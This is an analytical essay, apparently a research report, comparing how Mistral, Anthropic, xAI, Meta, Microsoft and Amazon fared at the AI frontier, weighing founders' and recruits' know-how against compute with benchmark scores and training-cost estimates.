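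Compute alone can't easily explain this delay, since DeepSeek also had much less of it than the American leaders. But DeepSeek may have had at least as much money as Mistral, since its estimated spending on hardware was about as much as Mistral raised in its first year. The two labs ended up competing for the same place among open models, although only Mistral had a founding team from DeepMind and Meta, so the founders' early advantage seems to have worn off within about two years.

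New recruits could have refreshed that know-how. Some researchers did move from OpenAI to Mistral, but Epoch AI observes that researchers also move from labs with little compute to labs with more. A lab that pays less and offers fewer chips for experiments is at a disadvantage in recruiting and keeping researchers.

Mistral also chose to build small models that run cheaply, sell them to companies and governments that want to keep control of their data, and release many of them openly. A company with these customers has less reason to chase the highest score. But the founders had planned from the start to rival the largest companies, and Mensch told Gil that efficiency came first and that scaling up had to wait until the company raised more money. The change of emphasis was therefore at least partly a response to what they could afford.

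### What it took for Anthropic to stay level

Of the three labs, only Anthropic has stayed at the frontier since March 2024. In 2026 its Claude Fable 5 scored highest among the models Yaroslavvb compared. Reviewers of other companies' models, including Gerke, treat Anthropic and OpenAI as the leaders.

Anthropic had far more money than the other two when it caught up. It raised $450 million in May 2023, Amazon promised up to $4 billion that September, and Google reportedly agreed to $2 billion in October. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The 2023 figure alone was not much less than the total Mistral had raised when it released Mistral Large. Since then, Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

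Anthropic, the lab that kept pace, was the one with the money to do so. Its team also seems to have made a difference. Epoch AI judges that Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI, its main rival, in 2025, so an able team seems to have made up for a gap of about two and a half times. Mistral faced a much larger gap. Even its new data centre would hold the equivalent of perhaps 35,000 H100s, while Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than a million at the end of 2025. Nothing in Mistral's record suggests that know-how can close a thirtyfold gap for long.

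These figures don't show how much of Anthropic's efficiency came from OpenAI. Its founders brought the scaling laws and what they had learned from GPT-3, both largely public by 2022. By the time of Claude 3, they had spent three years running their own experiments, and the company must have gained much of its knowledge after they left OpenAI.

The founders could immediately build what they had built before. Anthropic trained models like GPT-3 in under a year, and Mistral made a model like LLaMA, but better, in five months. Going beyond that took Anthropic about three years and several billion dollars. Mistral and Inflection got almost as far with less, after the same result had become much cheaper, but neither could pay for the next steps.

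Anthropic took a large part of the team behind GPT-3 from the company that was then in the lead, while Mistral's founders came from labs that had not yet matched GPT-4. This fits the pattern Agarwal and colleagues found among disk drive makers, where stronger parent companies had stronger spin-offs. Investors could see this difference in 2021 and 2023, and it probably helped Anthropic raise more money, so it is hard to say how much of its lead over Mistral came from what its founders knew.

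## xAI: large compute and a team that later left

Unlike Mistral and Inflection, xAI could pay for the next step. Within a year and a half of its founding it had one of the world's largest training clusters, so its record is good evidence on whether hardware can substitute for know-how that a lab has not yet built up. Elon Musk's eleven co-founders then left one by one, the last in March 2026. The lab's results without them are evidence of where its know-how lay.

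### The founding team

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He set up xAI in March 2023 and launched it publicly on 12 July, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Elon Musk face à une fuite de talents* (2026). Grok 3 took 23 months counting from March, or 19 counting from the public launch.

Nine of the co-founders came from Google, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Microsoft. Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Jimmy Ba, a professor at the University of Toronto, had co-written the 2014 paper on Adam, for years the usual method of adjusting a model's parameters during training. Ross Nordeen had managed technical programmes for Tesla's self-driving team, according to Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years*.

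xAI's founders came from six employers and had never built a large model as a group, whereas several of Anthropic's founders had trained GPT-3 together. If Amodei is right that the most valuable know-how is collective, xAI's founders brought less of it than their individual records suggest.

### From Grok-1 to Grok 4

xAI released Grok-1 in November 2023, eight months after its founding. By the company's own figures the model scored 73% on MMLU, three points above GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had used for the first ChatGPT a year earlier. The table compares xAI's main models with the best public rival on the same test.

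| Model | Release | Test | Score | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | MMLU | 73% | GPT-4, 86.4% |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | MMLU | 87.5% | GPT-4o, 88.7% |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | GPQA | 84.6% | o3-mini, 79.7% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Artificial Analysis index, 2025 version | 73 | o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, August 2026 version | 61 | Claude Opus 5, 63 |

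The developers themselves reported the scores in the first three rows, and Grok 3's lead is doubtful. xAI had the model answer each question 64 times and counted the most common answer, while OpenAI's figure for o3-mini came from single attempts. On a mathematics competition for which both companies' single-attempt scores were available, o3-mini scored higher. OpenAI's o1 still ranked first on Epoch AI's index a month after Grok 3's launch.

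Grok 4 has a better claim because it led the Artificial Analysis index, which is based on tests the firm ran itself, 28 months after xAI's founding. But paying customers were less impressed. According to The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that Grok 4 cost about as much as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and performed worse, especially at coding. Anthropic's larger model, Claude Opus 4, had scored only 64 on the Artificial Analysis index.

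### Colossus

xAI trained Grok 2 on fewer than 8,000 GPUs, by Musk's account. For Grok 3 it built Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The company installed the first 100,000 GPUs in 122 days and another 100,000 in a further 92. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, judged it the largest single cluster then in full operation, leaving aside Google, which trains across several sites.

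xAI built its second cluster almost as fast. It bought a warehouse in Memphis on 7 March 2025, and by 22 August Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted enough cooling equipment there for about 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. They estimated that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to reach a similar amount. Residents of Memphis objected to gas turbines, so xAI bought a disused power plant just across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators let it run turbines for up to a year without a permit.

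Building this quickly takes a different kind of know-how, about land, power and construction, which probably came more from Tesla and SpaceX than from anyone who had worked at DeepMind. xAI's hardware is therefore partly a product of know-how too.

### How much compute Grok 3 and Grok 4 used

xAI has not published a training compute figure for either model, so outsiders estimate it. They can work from the company's own comparisons. At the launch of Grok 3, xAI showed a chart that put Grok 2 slightly above GPT-4, or at around 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A member of the team said that Grok 3 had used ten times as much as Grok 2, and Musk said 15 times. That gives 3 × 10²⁶ to 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although Musk may have been comparing the number of GPUs.

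The other method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. The first 100,000 GPUs were ready around the start of September 2024, and the second 100,000 no earlier than December. xAI had finished pretraining by January, so most of the work must have run on the first half of the cluster. At 40% of their top speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in three months. The total would be 2.3 × 10²⁶ at 30%, and 5.2 × 10²⁶ at 50% for four months. Reasonable assumptions give totals that differ by a little more than a factor of two, and the company's remarks imply a figure in the middle of that range.

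Grok 4's training compute is harder to estimate because most of its additional compute went into reinforcement learning. xAI said it ran this stage at the scale of pretraining, which could mean a total of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP or more. Epoch AI's model database lists about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The lower figure is plausible because chips are less busy during reinforcement learning than during pretraining, so they perform fewer operations per GPU-hour.

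### What inefficiency costs

Epoch AI judges that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. It said this in passing, while explaining why the models with the most training compute aren't always the best, and didn't estimate how inefficient they were.

Grok 3 did not displace o1 at the top of Epoch AI's index, although it took seven to eleven times as much compute as Epoch AI's guess of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1. That guess assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute afterwards. If o1 took 10²⁶ FLOP in all, which OpenAI's hardware at the time would have allowed, Grok 3 used only three to five times as much.

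Suppose one lab reaches a given score with 10²⁶ FLOP and a less efficient lab needs five times as much. At the chip prices used earlier, the less efficient lab would pay $700 million to just over $1 billion, compared with $140 million to $210 million for its rival. Its run would also fill a cluster of 200,000 H100s for 72 days instead of about two weeks, and its researchers could not use those chips for experiments during that time.

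At RAND's rate of algorithmic progress, a lab that is three times less efficient is 13 months behind in methods, and one that is five times less efficient is 19 months behind. xAI seems to have made up for a delay of about that length with more chips, since Grok 4 still led the index. Hardware can therefore compensate for weaker methods, at a cost of several hundred million dollars per model. That cost rises with each generation. If rivals' training runs grow tenfold, a lab that is still five times less efficient has to spend several billion dollars extra to get the same result.

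xAI could afford that price, so a shortage of chips can't explain why it fell behind later. Internal documents indicated that it used less than half of Colossus's capacity in 2025, according to a New York Times report summarised in TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*. By the formula Tadepalli borrowed from Greenblatt, a lab that leaves half its research chips idle progresses about 73% as fast as it would using all of them. Some of the spare capacity was probably meant for customers who never came. Either way, xAI had more hardware than its staff could turn into better models or products.

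### The co-founders leave

By then the founding team was breaking up. The departures in the table come from reports in Fortune (2026), Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026), Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) and The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Toby Pohlen's departure date comes from the Chinese technology site DoNews.

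| Co-founder | Came from | Left xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | Mid-2024 |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | February 2025 |
| Igor Babuschkin | Google DeepMind, earlier OpenAI | August 2025 |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft | January 2026 |
| Tony Wu | Google | February 2026 |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | February 2026 |
| Toby Pohlen | Google DeepMind | Late February 2026 |
| Zihang Dai | Google | By mid-March 2026 |
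| Guodong Zhang | Google DeepMind | 12 March 2026 |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google DeepMind | Late March 2026 |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | 27 March 2026 |

Those who left included the heads of most of the lab's technical work. Wu led the reasoning team, Zhang led image generation and Kroiss led pretraining. Kosic, who ran infrastructure, went back to OpenAI, which xAI sued a year later over other departing staff. Yang left because of Lyme disease, and Babuschkin left to start an investment firm. Ba resigned amid tension over demands for better models, according to The Next Web.

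Those demands make the departures hard to use as a simple test, because the lab was already slipping. On 12 March Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up. He also admitted that its coding tools could not compete with Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Researchers are more likely to leave a lab that is falling behind, so some probably left xAI for that reason, and their leaving can't have caused the earlier lag.

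The period after March is more informative. If xAI's know-how was mostly in its founders' heads, its models should have dropped further behind once the projects the founders had started were finished. If that know-how had passed into the lab's code, data and remaining staff, the lab should have kept its position. The Next Web expected xAI to fall further behind, concluding that "no amount of capital can rebuild a research culture" after the people who created it have gone.

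### Grok 4.6

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 in a share deal that valued the lab at $250 billion. In May, Musk dissolved xAI as a separate company and renamed it SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, four and a half months after the last co-founder left.

Artificial Analysis's *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 on the index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Claude Fable 5 at 62 and Claude Opus 5 at 63. Grok 4.5 had scored 56 and Grok 4.3 had scored 38. Grok 4.6 cost users less than half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it finished long office tasks in about half as many steps as Claude Opus 5.

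Grok 4.6 compared less well with the leading models on harder tests. Artificial Analysis found it level with them on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models complete tasks by typing commands to a computer. On version 3.0, it scored 26% against 34.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026). On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Grok 4.6 scored 65.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73%. Grok 4.6 was a near-frontier model, though somewhat further from the best at programming than one would expect from its index score.

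The lab did not collapse when its founders left, possibly because it had kept what they knew. SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.6 built on Grok 4.5, with a longer supplemental training run, better data and an improved training recipe. The lab used Grok 4.5 to rewrite the sample answers for post-training, then trained the new model by reinforcement learning on office work, coding and engineering design. A lab can do all of this without knowing how its former staff arrived at the original recipe, because it still has their models, code and datasets.

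The timing also makes it possible that Grok 4.5 drew on the founders' own work. A supplemental run adds to a model that has already been pretrained, and SpaceXAI did not say when it had trained that base. Kroiss ran pretraining until late March, and Grok 4.5 became available to the public on 9 July, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026). A new three-month pretraining run would have left only about two of those 15 weeks for the later stages. Unless the lab worked extremely fast, Grok 4.5 rested partly on decisions that the departed team had made.

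### New people, Cursor and chips

Musk also brought in replacements. In March xAI hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, two senior engineers from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. In April SpaceX gave Cursor access to its computing infrastructure to train more advanced models, according to Business Insider Japan's *AIコーディングの主導権獲得を目指すSpaceX、CursorをGrok Buildに改称*. SpaceX later agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion.

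SpaceX completed the purchase around 15 August, three days after Grok 4.6 came out, so the purchase can't account for the model. The partnership could have helped, because Cursor's staff had spent years watching where AI models fail at programming, and that knowledge is useful for building reinforcement learning tasks. But the score on Cursor's own benchmark rose only from 66.7% for Grok 4.5 to 69.9% for Grok 4.6. Grok 4.6 improved much more on office work, where Cursor had no special expertise, so Cursor's contribution to the improvement was probably modest. It may have been larger for Grok 4.5, which the lab developed while the two companies were working together.

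Cursor also sells access to other companies' models, so Grok may have learned from its rivals' outputs. In August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI reversed that decision on 2 December after SpaceX accepted stronger limits on using OpenAI's outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. OpenAI's worry is not evidence that SpaceX trained Grok on rivals' outputs. SpaceXAI says that model-generated data went into Grok 4.6, and names only Grok 4.5 as a source.

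Compute is the other possible explanation for the recovery. The lab trained on Colossus 2 after May, when SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 GPUs, to Anthropic, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Grok 4.6's long training runs required a cluster of that kind. But the lab also had plenty of chips while it was slipping behind in late 2025 and early 2026, so chips alone can't explain why it recovered. Between March and August it also changed its managers, many of its engineers and much of its data. These changes in people and methods explain the recovery better, although the growth of Colossus 2 may have helped.

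If that is right, the departures show that a lab with enough money can replace its founders' know-how, or buy an equivalent, within months. That doesn't mean the know-how was worthless, since SpaceX was ready to pay $60 billion for Cursor's people, product and data.

### Since August

The recovery has not lasted so far. Even in the week of the Cursor deal, Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" (Pearl, 2026, *Not 'Used to Losing'*). Axios reported that he had predicted Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models". SpaceX released it on 21 September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the next day.

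On 10 November Musk said that the next model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Opus 5.5 and that Grok 5 would pass it within two or three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. By early December only some users had access to Grok 4.8, and Anthropic had moved on to Claude Fable 5.2, which led the Artificial Analysis index in November. Mike Nicolls, the president of SpaceX's AI division, told staff that month that they were falling behind Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*.

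This could be the delayed loss you would expect if the founders' know-how mattered and the lab slowed only after using up what they left behind. But the lab was also rebuilding its tools. Musk said that his engineers had replaced the software for reinforcement learning and for running finished models with new code in C and C++, with help from staff of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business. Such a rewrite discards some of what earlier engineers learned, and it usually slows a lab for a while even if it helps later. We can't separate these causes from one slow autumn, but we might be able to after several more releases.

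SpaceX also sells computing capacity to other AI companies, including the start-up Reflection AI. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of its capacity, and Google has agreed to pay $800 million to $920 million a month. The New York Times reported that in August Musk renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete" and told staff that he cared more about revenue per GPU than about benchmark scores.

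These contracts are perhaps the best evidence on whether hardware can replace know-how. Anthropic pays more for the chips than SpaceX could earn by running Grok on them. In May, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion. Part of that difference comes from Anthropic's sales and reputation, and the rest from models that customers prefer. SpaceX had the chips and money to build such models itself. It reached the top group twice, with Grok 4 and Grok 4.6, but did not stay there long either time.

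## Meta and other large companies that hired whole teams

In 2025 Meta already owned one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips, and after a disappointing release it spent billions of dollars hiring new people. SpaceX, by contrast, kept its chips but lost the people who had built its models. Comparing Meta's models from before and after the hiring is the closest thing to an experiment on how much hired researchers contribute, although Meta changed several other things at the same time.

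### Llama 4

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and the stronger Llama 4 Maverick. Meta had advertised a high Chatbot Arena rank for a version of Maverick it had not released, and the released version ranked far lower. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores. Critics also alleged that benchmark answers had got into the training data, which a Meta executive denied at the time, according to *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026).

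Meta had many times DeepSeek's compute but not a better model, so a shortage of chips can't explain the result. Meta reported that pretraining Maverick took 2.38 million H100-hours, slightly fewer GPU-hours than DeepSeek had used for V3. That figure leaves out Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta used as Maverick's teacher and announced but did not release. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said in early 2024 that the company would have the equivalent of almost 600,000 H100s by the end of that year. A fleet that size could do 2.38 million GPU-hours of work in about four hours.

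Meta was closer to the frontier before Llama 4. In July 2024, more than a year after Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left to found Mistral, Meta released an open-weight model roughly as capable as GPT-4. Llama 4 was therefore a low point, and a comparison that starts there will make Meta's later models look better.

### Whom Meta hired

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, Meta's first chief AI officer. Scale AI supplies labs with labelled examples and human judgements for post-training. Wang had never run a lab that trained frontier models, but OpenAI and Google had been among Scale's customers, so he knew a good deal about the data leading labs were buying.

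Wang and Zuckerberg then recruited researchers from rival labs, offering pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including equity. At the end of June, Zuckerberg announced a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and named eleven recruits, including seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. In July he made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, the unit's chief scientist. Zhao had worked on ChatGPT and GPT-4 at OpenAI.

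Several of Meta's recruits from OpenAI had worked there on reasoning models, which Meta had not yet released. Meta was therefore getting the expertise it most obviously lacked from people who had been using it weeks earlier.

The new group joined a large organisation that mostly stayed in place. Meta cut about 600 jobs from the unit that October but spared the small team of recruits training its main models. A few recruits returned to OpenAI within weeks. Weiss reports that staff felt whiplash as Wang and Zuckerberg rebuilt the team.

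### Muse Spark

Meta released the unit's first language model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, about nine months after forming the unit. It was Meta's first reasoning model and its first major language model without open weights. Meta did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training data.

Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) scored the model 52 on its index and Maverick 18. Only three models scored higher. DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* lists them as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at 57 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 53. Just after the index was revised in January, no model scored above 50, so the frontier had passed Muse Spark's score less than three months before Muse Spark's result. By the lag measure, Meta was about as close to the frontier as the best Chinese labs, or a little closer.

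Muse Spark was weaker at coding and agentic work. It scored 47 on a combined coding index, against 57 for GPT-5.4. On GDPval-AA, a test of realistic office work, it scored 1,427 against GPT-5.4's 1,676. The test uses the Elo scale from chess, on which a 249-point gap implies that judges would prefer GPT-5.4's work about four times in five. Wang conceded that the model had "rough edges" and said bigger models were in development, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*.

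Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) credits a pretraining system that the company rebuilt over those nine months, changing the model's architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts its parameters) and the selection of data. Meta says the new recipe can match Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute. To get this figure, its researchers trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law to the results and calculated how much training each recipe would need to reach a given level of performance.

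At the rate of progress RAND estimates, the field should have become about three times as efficient in the year between the two models, and a tenfold gain would take a little over two years. Meta therefore seems to have gained about three times as much as a lab that kept up with the field, as one would expect if its recruits brought better methods.

There are reasons to discount the claim. Meta started from a poor model, so part of the gain may have come from fixing mistakes that other labs had not made. It also projected the result from small models, and some methods work differently in larger ones. Meta said that Muse Spark was much more efficient than the leading base models "available for comparison", but OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their base models, so the comparison can't show whether Meta had matched the labs its recruits came from.

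Meta also said it had stabilised large-scale reinforcement learning, which often breaks down, and reported smooth gains on both the training tasks and tasks the model had not seen. It penalised the model for thinking too long, and the model eventually learned to solve the same problems with fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis' measurements support the claim of efficiency. Muse Spark used 58 million tokens to complete the index, against 120 million for GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6. Papers describe this kind of training know-how badly, and several recruits had practised it at OpenAI or DeepMind.

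### From Muse Spark 1.1 to Muse Wonder

Meta then released a stronger model almost every month. The table shows each model's score on the Artificial Analysis index at launch, alongside the score of the best public model on the same version of the index. Because the index changed between releases, the gaps between the two scores are a better guide than the scores themselves.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Score | Best public model | Gap |
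|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, 57 | 5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | 54 | Claude Opus 5, 61 | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | 61 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | 5 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 2 |

The July figures show how much the April result depended on the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) re-scored the April model at 43 and GPT-5.4 at 51 on the newer version of the index, widening the gap from five points to eight although neither model had changed. Muse Spark 1.1 regained that ground, but Anthropic and OpenAI had by then released much stronger models.

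Meta's improvement over the summer was largely in agentic work. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reported that Meta's score on the newer office-work test had risen by 260 points in a month, enough for the new model to be preferred to its predecessor about four times in five. It ranked fifth among the models the firm had tested. In the same month Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop. Axios reported that Meta was trying to "squeeze the frontier from below" with models that performed well and cost much less than its rivals'. A Meta employee told Axios that week that the company felt behind in both model performance and development. Muse Spark 1.2 was seven points below the leader, which supports that view.

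A month later, the employee's view looked too pessimistic. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) was subtitled "Meta reaches the frontier". Muse Spark 1.3 scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and cost about 40% less per task than either. A version limited to Meta's partners scored 62, behind only two models, both from Anthropic.

On 12 October Meta released two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* reported that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which both scored 53. Muse Wonder scored 52.

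Two weeks later Artificial Analysis replaced much of the index, and Meta's position got much worse. In the new version, private test sets or questions with withheld answers make up 60% of the weight, and research tasks and harder programming problems replace some older tests. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so Muse Wonder Full scored at most 50. Muse Wonder scored 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026), thirteen points behind GPT-6 Astra's 57. The gap between those two had been one point before the change.

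One possible explanation is that Meta had concentrated its training on the kinds of task in the old index. But the new tests also cover more of what Meta's models had always done badly, and they widened the gap for other labs too, with Moonshot's best model going from three points behind the leader to twelve. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) gives some support to the first explanation. It compares performance on the kinds of task that Meta had targeted in post-training with performance on other tasks. For a given score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the others than Muse Spark 1.3's results would predict. The September model was therefore less capable in general than its scores suggested.

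Anthropic and OpenAI then moved further ahead. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies whose models offer the best score for their cost. Meta's Muse Ember scores 36, the same as Claude Haiku 5.5, at about a third of the cost per task. But Meta's strongest model is now at least 15 points behind the best.

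### How much the recruits explain

The rise from 18 to 52 is too large to credit to the recruits alone. Muse Spark reasons before it answers and Maverick does not, which probably accounts for much of the rise. Artificial Analysis' tests of recent models at different settings give a rough idea of how much. On October's new index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 when set to reason briefly and 58 when set to reason at length. For the other models whose results the firm described, the gap ranged from 10 to 29 points, depending on the model and the version of the index. If reasoning added as much to Muse Spark's score, it explains between a third and most of the 34-point rise.

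Meta's work on reasoning is partly connected to its hiring, because it had recruited some of the people who first made reasoning models work. But by then it could also have learned the method from DeepSeek's published account of R1.

Progress that was open to everyone could explain about as much. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Maverick a score of 14 on the then-current version of its index. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.6 27B, which has about a fifteenth of Maverick's total parameters, scored 38. A competent team starting from public methods in 2026 could therefore beat Maverick by 24 points with a small model. Muse Glimmer, Meta's own model of about that size, scored 35. The 24-point gap between Qwen and Maverick overlaps with the effect of reasoning, since the Qwen model reasons too, so the two shouldn't be added together.

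Zhipu and Moonshot make a better comparison, because they had almost no recruits from American frontier labs and far less compute than Meta. Muse Spark was ahead of Zhipu's GLM-5.1 in April. Muse Spark 1.1 tied with GLM-5.2 in July, and Muse Spark 1.2 was three points behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 in August. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 beat GLM-5.3 by one point. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six labs, including Meta, with models above 50 in mid-July. Despite its spending, Meta was about level with the best Chinese labs that summer.

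Meta compares better on tests with private questions. On the October index, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 fell to 32, below even Muse Ember, Meta's cheapest model, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, two points above Muse Wonder. If the Chinese labs owe much of their performance on public tests to distillation, these scores suggest that Meta's team has learned something more general than Zhipu's has. Meta also has much more compute than Zhipu, so its recruits don't fully explain this difference either.

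Meta's capital expenditure rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, and it planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, according to the developer news site daily.dev. Much of this goes on buildings and on chips for advertising and social media. If the compute available for AI research doubled, the formula Tadepalli borrowed from Greenblatt implies that methods improved about 37% faster, so nine months of work achieved what would otherwise have taken a year. That helps, but it can't explain a jump from far behind to fourth place. Meta also says it designed Muse Spark to be small and fast, so a huge final training run is unlikely to explain its score.

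Muse Wonder depended more on computing power. Meta trained it at Prometheus, its new data centre, which draws about a gigawatt, and attributed its better performance on unfamiliar tasks to its larger base model. The recruits and the new recipe may have closed most of Meta's gap with the leading labs in April, while more compute may have accounted for much of the improvement in October.

In March 2026 Zuckerberg also created an applied AI engineering unit under Maher Saba, a vice-president from the company's virtual-reality division. An internal memo described the unit's purpose as building "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster", according to Kahn. Weiss reports that the unit pulled in engineers and developers for data-collection tasks that some of them found mind-numbing. The large gains in agentic work came in the following months. Nobody outside Meta knows how much the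 data contributed, but models need examples of people doing office work and programming to improve at those tasks. If the data did help, some of the credit belongs to engineers who were at Meta before the recruits came.

Meta's next model would probably have been better than Llama 4 whoever built it. Meta had matched GPT-4 in 2024 and was unlikely to fail as badly twice in a row, particularly when it could copy DeepSeek's methods.

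The recruits seem to have provided speed and the ability to use what was already public. In April 2025 Meta had the chips, the money and access to everything DeepSeek had published, and it still released Llama 4. Meta said the rebuild took nine months and was faster than any of its previous development cycles. Song and colleagues' findings suggest that a company as tied to its own past work as Meta was to Llama would learn less from recruits, but Meta chose to discard its old training system. Meta could have done that without recruits, but the old team might have found it harder to give up its own work. The case for the recruits would be stronger if Meta had moved clearly ahead of the labs that worked without them, and until October it had not.

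### Microsoft and Inflection's staff

Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, 15 months before Meta did something similar. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and put Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman in charge of a new division, Microsoft AI. Microsoft had far more chips than Inflection could have bought.

Microsoft's AI division did not release a large general-purpose language model until August 2025, 17 months after it hired Inflection's team. Microsoft said it had trained the model, MAI-1-preview, on about 15,000 H100s, three times as many as Inflection had used for Inflection-2 but less than a tenth of the number then in xAI's Colossus. The model entered Chatbot Arena in 13th place. The team had come close to the frontier at Inflection on a start-up's budget, but was further from it after 17 months at Microsoft, despite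 the company's far greater resources.

Microsoft had less reason than Meta to hurry. It could use OpenAI's models in its products, and its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own until the two companies renegotiated in autumn 2025. Suleyman formed a superintelligence team that November, after the restriction was lifted. MAI-1-preview is therefore weak evidence about what Inflection's staff could have done with Microsoft's full support. It does show that experienced people and a large fleet of chips don't produce a frontier model unless the company gives those people enough of the chips and a reason to use them.

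### Amazon and Adept's staff

Amazon hired David Luan, the chief executive of the start-up Adept, in June 2024, along with several of its other founders and about two-thirds of its employees. Luan had been a vice-president at OpenAI and had worked at Google before he co-founded Adept in 2022 to build agents that operate software for users. Adept had raised more than $400 million. When Luan's team left, they gave up trying to train ever larger models with a start-up's money, much as Inflection's founders had.

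Amazon gave the team a new laboratory in San Francisco to work on agents. In March 2025, nine months after the hiring, it released a preview of Nova Act, a model that carries out tasks in a web browser. Amazon reported success rates above 90% on its own tests of awkward page elements such as date pickers and pop-up windows. Nova Act took the same time as Muse Spark, but it was a much narrower product that did what Adept had set out to do. Amazon's general-purpose Nova models, announced in December 2024, came from a larger existing group.

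In December 2025 Amazon put its work on AI models, chips and quantum computing under one executive. Luan left early in 2026. Like Microsoft, Amazon had a frontier partner, Anthropic. It had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sold Claude to its cloud customers, so it could make money from the best models without building them.

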